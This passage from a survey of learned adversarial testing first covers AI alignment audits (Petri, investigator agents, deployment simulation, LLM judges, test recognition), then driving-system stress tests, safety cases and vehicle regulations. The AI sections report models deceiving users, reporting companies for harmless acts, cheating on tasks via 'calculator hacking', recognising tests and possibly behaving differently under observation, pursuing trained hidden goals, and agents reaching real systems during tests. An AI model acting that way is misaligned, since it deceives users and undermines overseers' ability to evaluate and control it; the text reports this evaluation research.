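In its first study, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models took turns as tester, producing 555 transcripts for each model under test, and the same five judged every transcript. Average scores for misaligned behaviour, a catch-all for anything concerning, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most. Anthropic used testers and judges from three companies partly because it was ranking its own models against competitors'.

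A smaller experiment on whistleblowing was more informative because the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. In Anthropic's charts for seven models, removing the model's freedom to act on its own had the largest or nearly the largest effect for each model. GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This suggests they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story rather than weighing the harm.

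The tester's ability limits what an audit can find. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the tester, it mistook itself for the model under test about 10% of the time. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the background information researchers give a tester can change which behaviours the tester brings out.

Researchers can measure this ability by planting flaws, as they did for face recognition. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes earlier Anthropic testers, which investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single tester found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many testers raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooling may have added little beyond extra attempts.

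### Testers trained by reinforcement learning

A trained tester keeps what it has learned from one case to the next. Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, trained such testers in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Given a target behaviour, such as a harmful answer or an invented fact, the tester writes prompts likely to produce it. Ideally, it would draw them from

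P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(prompt) × P(behaviour | prompt)

The first factor favours prompts that people might plausibly write, and the second favours prompts that trigger the behaviour. With the second factor alone, the tester could end up writing gibberish that happens to trigger it.

The researchers first train a reverse model, which predicts a prompt from a response. They then use reinforcement learning to train it to write prompts that make the model under test more likely to produce the target behaviour. Finally, they make the prompts more varied, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few that work. This method is much closer than Petri to the learned testers in earlier sections, but writing prompts is easier than simulating a company with staff, files and software.

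In later work, which Transluce summarises on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, trained testers wrote realistic prompts for openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The same project proposed a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs. One standard way to obtain such a bound starts from importance sampling. Let P be the assumed distribution of ordinary prompts, q the tester's distribution and f the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the overall rate p satisfies

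log p ≥ the average of log(P/q) + log f over the tester's prompts

For example, if every prompt in the test is 10,000 times as common there as in ordinary use and produces the behaviour half the time, the behaviour occurs in at least 1 in 20,000 ordinary cases. The reliability of this bound depends on how closely the assumed P matches ordinary use.

### The missing operating distribution

Nobody has an equivalent of radar records or traffic counts for everything people will ask an agent to do. A Petri average depends on how many seeds give the model a chance to misbehave in a particular way, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls that number "largely arbitrary". Adding 50 seeds about blackmail could raise a model's blackmail score without any change in the model. The averages can help compare models on the same seeds, but they are not failure probabilities.

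A company that already runs a popular chatbot can use its past conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes random conversations with an older model, deletes everything after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. A judge then labels the replies. The testing is random rather than learned, but it gives an estimate the company can check after release.

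They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming its rates would match the previous model's. The forecasts did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

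Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on tasks. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite its replies to conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining difference from the actual rate had to come mainly from the simulated environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. Without the errors caused by the simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

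The forecasts leave out business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they cover only one reply at a time. They are therefore least informative about agents that work with tools for hours, and the calculator-hacking error suggests that forecasts for such agents would be harder to get right.

### How often the judge is wrong

Identifying deception or flattery requires judgement, whereas a collision is easy to define. Language models became widely used as judges after a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), that study found over 80% agreement between the models and human raters on open-ended chat. Agreement varies more when the models judge misbehaviour.

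Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with a person who rated 65 transcripts for signs that the model had realized it was being tested. The average of two strong judges had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings, while the weakest judge had a correlation of 0.16. The 0.80 may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the person could read their anonymized scores and reasons while rating. The sample also included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so it could not reveal cases that every judge missed. The researchers did not check the scores for concerning behaviour against human ratings.

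*The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested a sycophancy judge on 73 responses. The judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.78 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but it missed three of the nine sycophantic responses. The human raters agreed much less with one another about severity, with an average κ of 0.21, so part of the difficulty lies in the concept. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked ten audits per judge, and one judge agreed with the human verdict on only seven. The paper acknowledges that samples this small can reveal only large errors.

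Judges may also favour particular models. In the first Petri study, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models mostly agreed with the other judges' scores.

A judge's errors, like a simulator's, matter most when real failures are rare. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a real failure and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 10 of every 11 flagged transcripts will be false alarms. People therefore need to read the flagged transcripts, as Anthropic recommends. A tester trained on the judge's scores can also exploit the judge's mistakes, just as a driving tester can exploit a rendering fault. Scoring the failures with a second judge that was not used in training would expose some of these mistakes.

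### Models that recognize the simulation

A language model, unlike collision avoidance software, might become more cautious because it is in a simulator. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

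These figures show what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models it studied. A model's activations can therefore contain this information even when its output doesn't mention it.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who showed that a model can be trained to behave differently in tests. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

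Petri's early transcripts were easy to distinguish from real conversations. The tester used "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked 5.8 times as many questions. Petri 2.0 added more realistic seeds and a filter that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were in a test. But when the tester made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, some models missed them, so a lower failure rate did not always mean better conduct.

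Ahlqvist and colleagues use a tester that writes four drafts of each message and revises each draft twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then picks the most realistic draft. To measure the effect, they showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it chose the audit as more realistic. If the transcripts were indistinguishable, it would choose the audit 50% of the time.

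| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improvement still leaves a large gap. Better wording may not close it, since *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that audits were recognizable because of their harmful scenarios and unnatural conversation structures. The measure is also imperfect, as Ahlqvist and colleagues found inconsistent rankings in which a model could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

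The more realistic audits found different failures. In one scenario, the model under test was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times when this was explicit in the system prompt, but when the prompt read like ordinary shop software, it produced a ranked table of sellers and did not object until the next turn. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models but fell for GPT-5.5. In the revised power station audit, where emissions stayed within the permit and the manager could be reached, GPT-5.5 sent a single alert through the approved channel.

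The revisions changed the scenarios as well as their realism, so these results do not show that models' recognition of tests had been hiding failures. Some audits also drifted from their seeds, most of all for GPT-5.5. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers would have to keep the request and the opportunity the same and vary only the clues that reveal a test. Unrealistic audits can also exaggerate failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

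Another approach is to use real software around the model. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs a coding agent such as Claude Code with its actual system prompt and tools, inside a sandbox meant to isolate it from other systems. In coding scenarios, this raised GPT-5.5's realism score from 0.1% to 3%, and combining it with revised messages raised the score to 9%. Tests that use real software must also be designed to contain the agent. In 2026, developers disclosed tests in which agents reached real systems, so engineers need to verify that a simulated environment is isolated before they rely on it.

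## Using a learned tester before a decision to deploy

A team deciding whether to release a model needs random tests, learned tests and physical tests. It also needs to choose its pass mark before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose one it knows the model meets.

The procedure below combines the methods described so far with published guidance on safety cases.

| Step | What the team has afterwards |
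|---|---|
| 1. Define the use, its conditions and what counts as failure | A claim that a test can contradict |
| 2. Validate the simulator for that use | A list of conditions in which simulated results are credible |
| 3. Fix the search budget and pass mark | A dated plan |
| 4. Run random tests | An upper bound on the failure probability in the simulator |
| 5. Run several separately trained testers | Individual failures, or a record of unsuccessful searches |
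| 6. Sort the failures by cause, likelihood and severity | A list of weaknesses in order of importance |
| 7. Repair | A new version, which still needs its own results |
| 8. Retest | Results for the version the team wants to release |
| 9. Confirm physically | Evidence that the simulated results hold outside the simulator |
| 10. Deploy with monitoring | Real failure counts, and a warning when conditions change |

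### Before the first run

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method starts from hazards of the whole system and derives rules for the model from them. In one example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. For the object detector, this means that no box it draws around a person may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A program can check this rule in every simulated case.

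The team may base the acceptable level of risk on the performance of an existing system, a standard or the judgment of people who know the work. It also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average over all conditions or to each condition, since a model can stay within the limit on average but exceed it in some conditions.

The team needs to validate the simulator only for this use. Hawkins and colleagues warn that sensor noise and changes in friction as parts wear are very difficult to simulate. If the model's behaviour in some condition depends on either, the team should test that condition on hardware rather than base claims about it on simulation.

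A pass mark for a learned test means little unless the plan also specifies the tester's settings. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes a tester that steers a few of the vehicles around a self-driving car. One term in its objective rewards dangerous behaviour, and another keeps the vehicles within the laws of physics and the traffic rules. With both terms, 51% of runs against a rule-based driving program ended in a collision. Removing the second term raised this to 88% for the same program, and vehicles left the road more often.

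### A limit of one failure in 10,000

Suppose a team will release a model only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. By the rule of three, about 30,000 random runs without a failure support that claim at 95% confidence, but only within the simulator and for cases that follow the operating distribution. If the team rejects a model after any failure, it will also reject many good ones. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. Allowing one or two failures requires more runs but passes more of the good models.

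| Failures allowed | Random runs needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 30,000 runs, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 47,500, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

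Now suppose that all 30,000 runs are clean, but a learned tester finds that the car does not brake for a pedestrian who has the low sun behind them. The failure looks credible, so the team has to judge how likely it is. It can draw random cases from that condition alone. If 40 out of 200 end in failure, and the condition makes up 1 in 5,000 cases in operation, the weakness adds this much to the failure probability:

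0.2 × 1/5,000 = 0.00004

That is 40% of the limit. The clean random test is consistent with this, because 30,000 runs would include only about six such cases and would have a 30% chance of showing no failure. On these numbers the model may still be within the limit, but if low sun is really three times as common, this weakness alone adds 0.00012, which exceeds the limit. The decision therefore depends on how good the team's records of low sun are.

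How a failure affects the decision to deploy depends partly on what the team has claimed about the system. Suppose a learned tester finds in simulation that a self-driving car fails in low sun. If the failure happens again on a test track, the team can no longer claim that the car is safe in low sun, even if it performs well on average. The team might then refuse to release the car, or release it only for use at other times of day.

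If the tester had found nothing, that alone would not have supported the release, because the rule of three does not apply to cases chosen by a search. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence if the same tester, with the same budget, has found faults that the team planted in copies of the model. Even then, it suggests only that the model has no faults like the planted ones.

### Several testers and a sorted list

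No single tester works best against every model. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares several in simulated traffic. Against a car that repeated a recorded drive, a tester called CAT succeeded in 95% of scenarios and another called SEAL in 64%. Against a car trained by reinforcement learning, CAT succeeded in 30% and SEAL in 31%, so a team that picked CAT because of the first result would have had no advantage over one using SEAL. Scores also vary between training runs of the same tester, as the ship experiment showed, so each tester needs several training runs.

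The overlap between two testers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose tester A finds 30 kinds, tester B finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. B found a third of the kinds A found. If B also found a third of all kinds, there are about 60 in total, and both testers have missed about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the testers search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Real testers tend to find the same easy failures, so the true total is probably higher.

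Before ranking the failures, the team has to remove simulator faults, repeats and collisions that no driver could have avoided. Validity rules such as those in *Dynasto* can do part of this automatically. The team then has to rank the remaining failures by more than frequency, because a simple count can make the more dangerous model look safer.

*Evaluation as Evolution* shows how this can happen. It used the same tester at the same strength to attack three driving programs. Two simple programs each collided in 51% of runs, at an average relative speed of about 2 metres per second. The third, BITS, which had learned part of its behaviour, collided in 26% of runs, but at an average of 19.7 metres per second. An impact at that speed has roughly 80 times the energy of one at the lower speed. The two simple programs also seem to need different repairs, despite their equal failure rates. One suffered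 mostly side impacts, which suggests that it handles vehicles cutting in poorly, while the other was hit about equally often at the front, side and rear.

### Repairs outside the model

A team can repair a failure without changing the model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that needs 80% accuracy but can't achieve it on every camera frame. The car can use the majority result over several frames instead. If errors were independent, a detector that was right 80% of the time would be right in at least three of five frames 94% of the time. But errors in neighbouring frames are seldom independent, and a learned tester would search for cases where the detector misses the same person in all five. The team therefore has to retest the whole system, including the majority vote.

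*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) mentions another option, a shield that replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe.

A third option is to restrict when the car is used, for example by keeping it off the road in low sun. This leaves the model unchanged, so the team can remove the low-sun cases from its earlier random results and keep the rest. If the team changes the model, it needs a fresh set of 30,000 runs, because the repair may have caused new failures elsewhere.

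Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a model passes by luck. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If a team submits ten such versions, each tested on newly drawn cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Assessors therefore need to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers often repair a model by training it on the failures that a tester found. *LLM-attacker* (2025), for example, uses language models to help create dangerous traffic scenarios. In simulation, a driving program trained on these scenarios crashed about half as often as one trained on replays of recorded traffic, in both normal and dangerous conditions.

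A driving program can still crash far too often for release after training on dangerous scenarios. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains a driving program only on dangerous scenarios that have a safe solution. This worked better than training without that restriction, but the program crashed in 14.8% of normal scenarios and 33.3% of adversarial ones. It completed an average of 78% of the route in normal scenarios and 70% in adversarial ones.

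Letting the tester adapt as the model improves may add little. *Adv-BMT* (2025) compares training on a fixed set of scenarios with training against a tester that responds to the car's recent driving, and reports only a slight improvement from the adaptive tester.

Training on dangerous cases can also make a model worse at ordinary driving. A car trained on too many scenarios in which other vehicles swerve into it may become too cautious to be useful. The training method in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* therefore gradually makes the dangerous scenarios more aggressive and more frequent. The random tests after retraining should show whether ordinary driving has suffered, as long as the team counts unfinished journeys and unnecessary braking as well as collisions.

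### A tester the developers have not seen

Once developers have trained a model on a tester's findings, that tester can no longer provide independent evidence about the model. The simplest form of the problem arises when a team reruns old failures. As a quick test of their simulated humanoids, Uesato and colleagues reran each finished model from the starting conditions in which it had fallen during training. One of the five models passed every such case, yet their learned tester needed, on average, no more than 56 runs to find a failure in any of the five. In the driving task, none of the old failures recurred either, although fewer than 20 of them were on tracks that could occur in the final test.

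The cases the model failed before are still worth rerunning, because another failure would show that the repair had not worked. Passing them shows only that the model now handles those cases.

A tester that generates new cases has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses and the tester can find 60 of them. Developers repair those 60, and the next search finds nothing, though 40 remain. A second tester with a 60% chance of finding each weakness, independently of the first, would find about 24 of the 40. In practice it would probably find fewer, because testers share simulators, scores and search methods.

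*Evaluation as Evolution* provides a partly independent check. After fine-tuning a driving program on the tester's scenarios, the researchers measured the improvement on a separate set of scenes and at a higher tester strength. Results on new scenes can show that the program has not merely memorised the old ones. But the same tester created the danger in both sets, so the experiment can't show whether the program would do better against a different tester.

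Hawkins and colleagues want developers kept away from verification data for a similar reason, which is that developers who see it may find ways around particular samples instead of solving the general problem. With a learned tester, hiding a list of cases is not enough, because developers who have the tester can generate as many similar cases as they like. The assessors also need to withhold the tester's reward, its settings and preferably its search method.

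How much separation a project needs depends on how critical the model is. Separate data may be enough for some models, while others need a separate team or organisation. Even a hidden tester gradually loses its independence, because it influences the model whenever the assessors report the failures it found and the developers repair them. The assessors therefore need another tester in reserve for the final test.

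### Comparing a new version with the old one

A new version can be safer on average and still fail in situations that the old one handled. Lee and colleagues looked for such failures with differential stress testing. They ran two aircraft simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with the older TCAS, and gave both the same random seed at every step. When ACAS X was the system under test, the tester's total reward was the sum of three parts:

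- R_E if ACAS X failed, or −d₁ if it did not
- −R_E if TCAS failed, or +d₂ if it did not
- the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators

Here d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances with ACAS X and TCAS, and R_E is the same large bonus as in ordinary adaptive stress testing. The tester's reward was highest when ACAS X failed, TCAS kept the aircraft far apart, and the disturbances were likely. If both systems failed, the bonus and the penalty cancelled out.

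The shared seed produces the same disturbances only while both systems behave alike. Once they give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed may make the pilots act differently. The pilots, rather than the systems, may therefore cause part of a difference in outcome. An engineer can check this by imposing the same manoeuvres on both simulations wherever the pilots are free to choose.

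Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with a near mid-air collision | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions that led to them | 10 | 22 |

The last row is better for comparing the two systems, because several paths from one starting position may be variants of the same failure. If the systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that ACAS X is safer. The random simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory are much stronger evidence, and only they give rates.

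The individual failures were more useful to the developers than the totals. ACAS X tends to wait longer than TCAS before it issues an alert. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, it alerted 121,267 aircraft, compared with 252,656 for TCAS. The differential test found an encounter in which an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X told it to level off too late to prevent a near mid-air collision, while TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier and kept them apart.

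TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one case it instructed two aircraft to manoeuvre just as they crossed in altitude, then reversed the instructions. Because the pilots took several seconds to respond, the aircraft crossed three times and came too close on the third.

Lee and colleagues judged all 28 ACAS X failures to be rare in operation. The same method would suit a team that has retrained a driving program, because it searches directly for anything the retraining made worse.

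### Physical tests and monitoring

The team next repeats its most serious simulated failures, and some of the passes, on real hardware. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using the actual system wherever possible. If that is impractical, engineers can connect the real computer or sensors to a simulated environment (hardware in the loop). They can also run the new system on live data while an established one stays in control (shadow deployment). In a medical example, a system for diagnosing eye disease advises hospital clinicians for six months, but the clinicians make every decision.

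Monitoring after release checks the assumptions behind the earlier tests. If a team tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. In the release example, the team would also count how often its cars encounter low sun and recalculate the failure probability if that frequency differs from the original figure.

A limited release can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the simulator. After 30,000 real cases without a failure, the team has the same upper bound on the failure rate as before, 1 in 10,000, provided that the cases are representative and someone would have noticed any failure.

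### Putting the results into a safety case

AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence for part of the argument. Most results from a learned test belong to verification, but some affect the claims about deployment.

| Result | Where it goes in AMLAS | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Verification results | The model meets its requirements on cases the developers have not used |
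| Failures found by testers | Verification results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The model meets its requirements, and the system can tolerate the model's known errors |
| Search budgets, settings and access to the tester | Verification log | The developers did not influence the verification |
| Comparison of the simulator with reality | Supporting argument and evidence | The test platform represents the real one |
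| Track tests | Integration test results | The complete system meets its requirements |
| Monitoring design and field records | Evidence for the deployment argument | The system stays safe in use |

A failure can send the developers back to any earlier stage, including the requirements. The weakest part of such a safety case is likely to be the claim that the test platform represents the real one. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence for that claim but do not develop that part of the argument further, so a team that relies on simulation has to develop it themselves.

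Imrie and colleagues, also at the University of York, adapted the method to models trained by reinforcement learning. Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system.

| | Requirement | Developers: 1,000 random trials | Independent team: 500 random trials | Independent team: 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
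|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle meets all three requirements in random trials but misses two when it starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the stage where the teams write their training and test plans. People chose this difficult condition, but a learned tester could search for other difficult conditions.

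The pass mark also needs a confidence level. The 57.6% result, from 250 trials, has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the 60.8% result has a margin of about 4, so the shortfall and the pass could both be due to chance. The time in unsafe zones rose more clearly, but the table gives only an average. The written requirement applies to every mission, and an average of 15.5 steps may include many missions with more than 20.

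*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a complete component, a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. It reports 34 pieces of evidence in the AMLAS process, so the test results are a small part of the safety case.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that AMLAS and similar methods do not suit newer driving models that combine vision, language and action and take instructions from the user. It argues that these methods leave out the hazards that the instructions create. A tester for such a car would have to vary the passenger's requests as well as the traffic.

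ACAS X is a documented case of learned testing contributing to a real approval. Lee and colleagues were on the validation team and tested prototypes during development, so they could report failures while the developers could still change the software.

They do not say how much their results counted in the certification case compared with the random simulations. They also used prototype version 0.8.5 for the single-system searches and version 0.10.3 for the comparison with TCAS, so the failures found in the earlier version do not necessarily apply to the later one or to the version that airlines install.

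## What standards and regulators ask of simulated tests

Regulators in most fields accept simulated tests as part of the evidence for approving a system, but rarely as all of it. Their rules deal mainly with whether the simulator is good enough for its purpose and leave developers to decide how to choose test cases, so learned testing is generally permitted but not required. Road vehicles have the most detailed rules.

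### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but the United States, China and Japan also supported the rules.

The forum voted twice on the same requirements, once under each of two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. If the first authority under the 1958 agreement accepts a poor simulator, vehicles approved on the basis of its results can therefore be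 sold in many countries.

The version of the rules under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, which had probably not taken effect by October 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it would take effect "in roughly one month", but the secretary of the working party behind the rules told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement's usual procedure, which gives governments six months to object. Countries that voted under the 1998 agreement still have to bring the rules into their own law.

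UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the 1998 version, requires manufacturers to validate an automated driving system (ADS) in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also write a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulation toolchain, the linked programs that make up the simulator. Authorities judge whether the simulated evidence is suitable and can demand audits, demonstrations or more tests.

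Manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they show that their systems are safe. In a meeting record published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. This allows manufacturers to use learned testing, which has no fixed list of test cases, but they can also omit it if the assessor finds the safety case convincing without it.

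Assessors can run confirmatory tests to check the claims in a safety case. An explanatory note on the draft, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), allows these tests to be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities. The tests may cover conditions the system is designed for, conditions at the edge of that range, or conditions outside it. An assessor could therefore use a learned tester that the developers have never seen, provided the manufacturer's simulator can run it.

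Some details were still undecided in the autumn of 2026. Two weeks before the vote, UNECE published a proposed amendment that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every toolchain. UNECE's guidance on how to judge a simulator, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), was still a draft, which the working party was due to discuss in September.

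UN officials and carmakers are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. The UK and the European Commission have proposed an approach based on Regulation No. 185, and OICA, the carmakers' international association, has proposed its own. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the unresolved issues, including levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications that authorities need. Until the officials and carmakers settle these issues, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator.

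### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for vehicles that drive themselves within a set area or between fixed points, and for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Manufacturers could originally register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March, adds safety requirements for valet parking in preparation for lifting that limit. It leaves the rules on simulators unchanged.

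Manufacturers can use simulation to support their safety argument, especially for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or road. But simulated tests cannot replace the physical tests required for approval. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they apply to the vehicle's intended use. These include a pedestrian dummy crossing the lane at 5 km/h and the vehicle in front braking to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more.

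The regulation has a separate part on whether a simulator is credible. Several of its requirements are directly relevant to learned testing:

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | Use in a learned test |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Store every simulator version used for approval and trace results to it | Engineers can replay a failure in the same simulator |
| Randomness | Measure how much random models vary and make exact reruns possible | Engineers can tell a repeatable failure from a glitch |
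| Software | Explore the inputs widely enough to find settings where the simulator is unstable or unrealistic | The tester has fewer simulator faults to exploit |
| Comparison with reality | Choose measures, scenarios and a tolerance, then show that the simulator meets them | Engineers know in which conditions to believe a failure |
| Uncertainty | Estimate how errors in the inputs and the model affect the results, and add safety margins if necessary | A narrow escape in simulation may not count as safe |

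The regulation gives no figure for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer sets the tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test. This makes sense because a simulator that is accurate enough for testing parking can be far too crude for motorway driving. However, how strict the requirement is depends on the authority's review.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the documents and may run physical tests to check the complete toolchain. However, it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains. UN rules apply similar credibility principles to driver assistance systems, where a person remains responsible for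 the vehicle.

The credibility assessment determines the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. A learned tester can easily leave that range because it steers its search toward failures. Engineers can restrict it to the accepted range or treat any failures it finds outside that range as leads for physical tests.

The safety margins could be large. The simulator that Fremont and colleagues used could not guarantee safety in any of their seven cases. A manufacturer could use a similar simulator to find dangerous cases but would struggle to prove with it that a case is safe.

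### Critical scenarios under the EU rules

The European Commission requires manufacturers to consider critical scenarios, which include very improbable events and conditions such as heavy rain or low sun that blinds a camera. Manufacturers can derive these scenarios from recorded data or by expert analysis. The parameters should cover reasonably foreseeable values, not only those already in databases. This is a good reason to use a learned tester, since it can try combinations that nobody has recorded, but the regulation does not require one. The regulation is more explicit about searching for simulator inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour than about searching for failures of the driving system.

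The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is no riskier than a human driver, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A car that is safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous in low sun would not meet the second condition. An engineer can use a learned tester to look for scenarios like this.

For most vehicles, the authority's tests must include some cut-ins in which a collision is unavoidable, so a collision does not always mean that the system has failed. The 2026 amendment is stricter for valet parking, where a self-parking car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses its path or stands in it. This makes failure easier to define, though engineers still have to exclude collisions that no car could avoid.

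After approval, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and other important problems within a month. Each year they must also show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before release. If collisions in low sun are five times as common as simulation predicted, the manufacturer has evidence that either the simulator or the assumed distribution of operating conditions was wrong.

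### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Companies also follow voluntary standards, which authorities and courts may use to judge whether a company took reasonable care. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. Regulation 2022/1426 requires assessors to be competent in the standard's 2019 predecessor.

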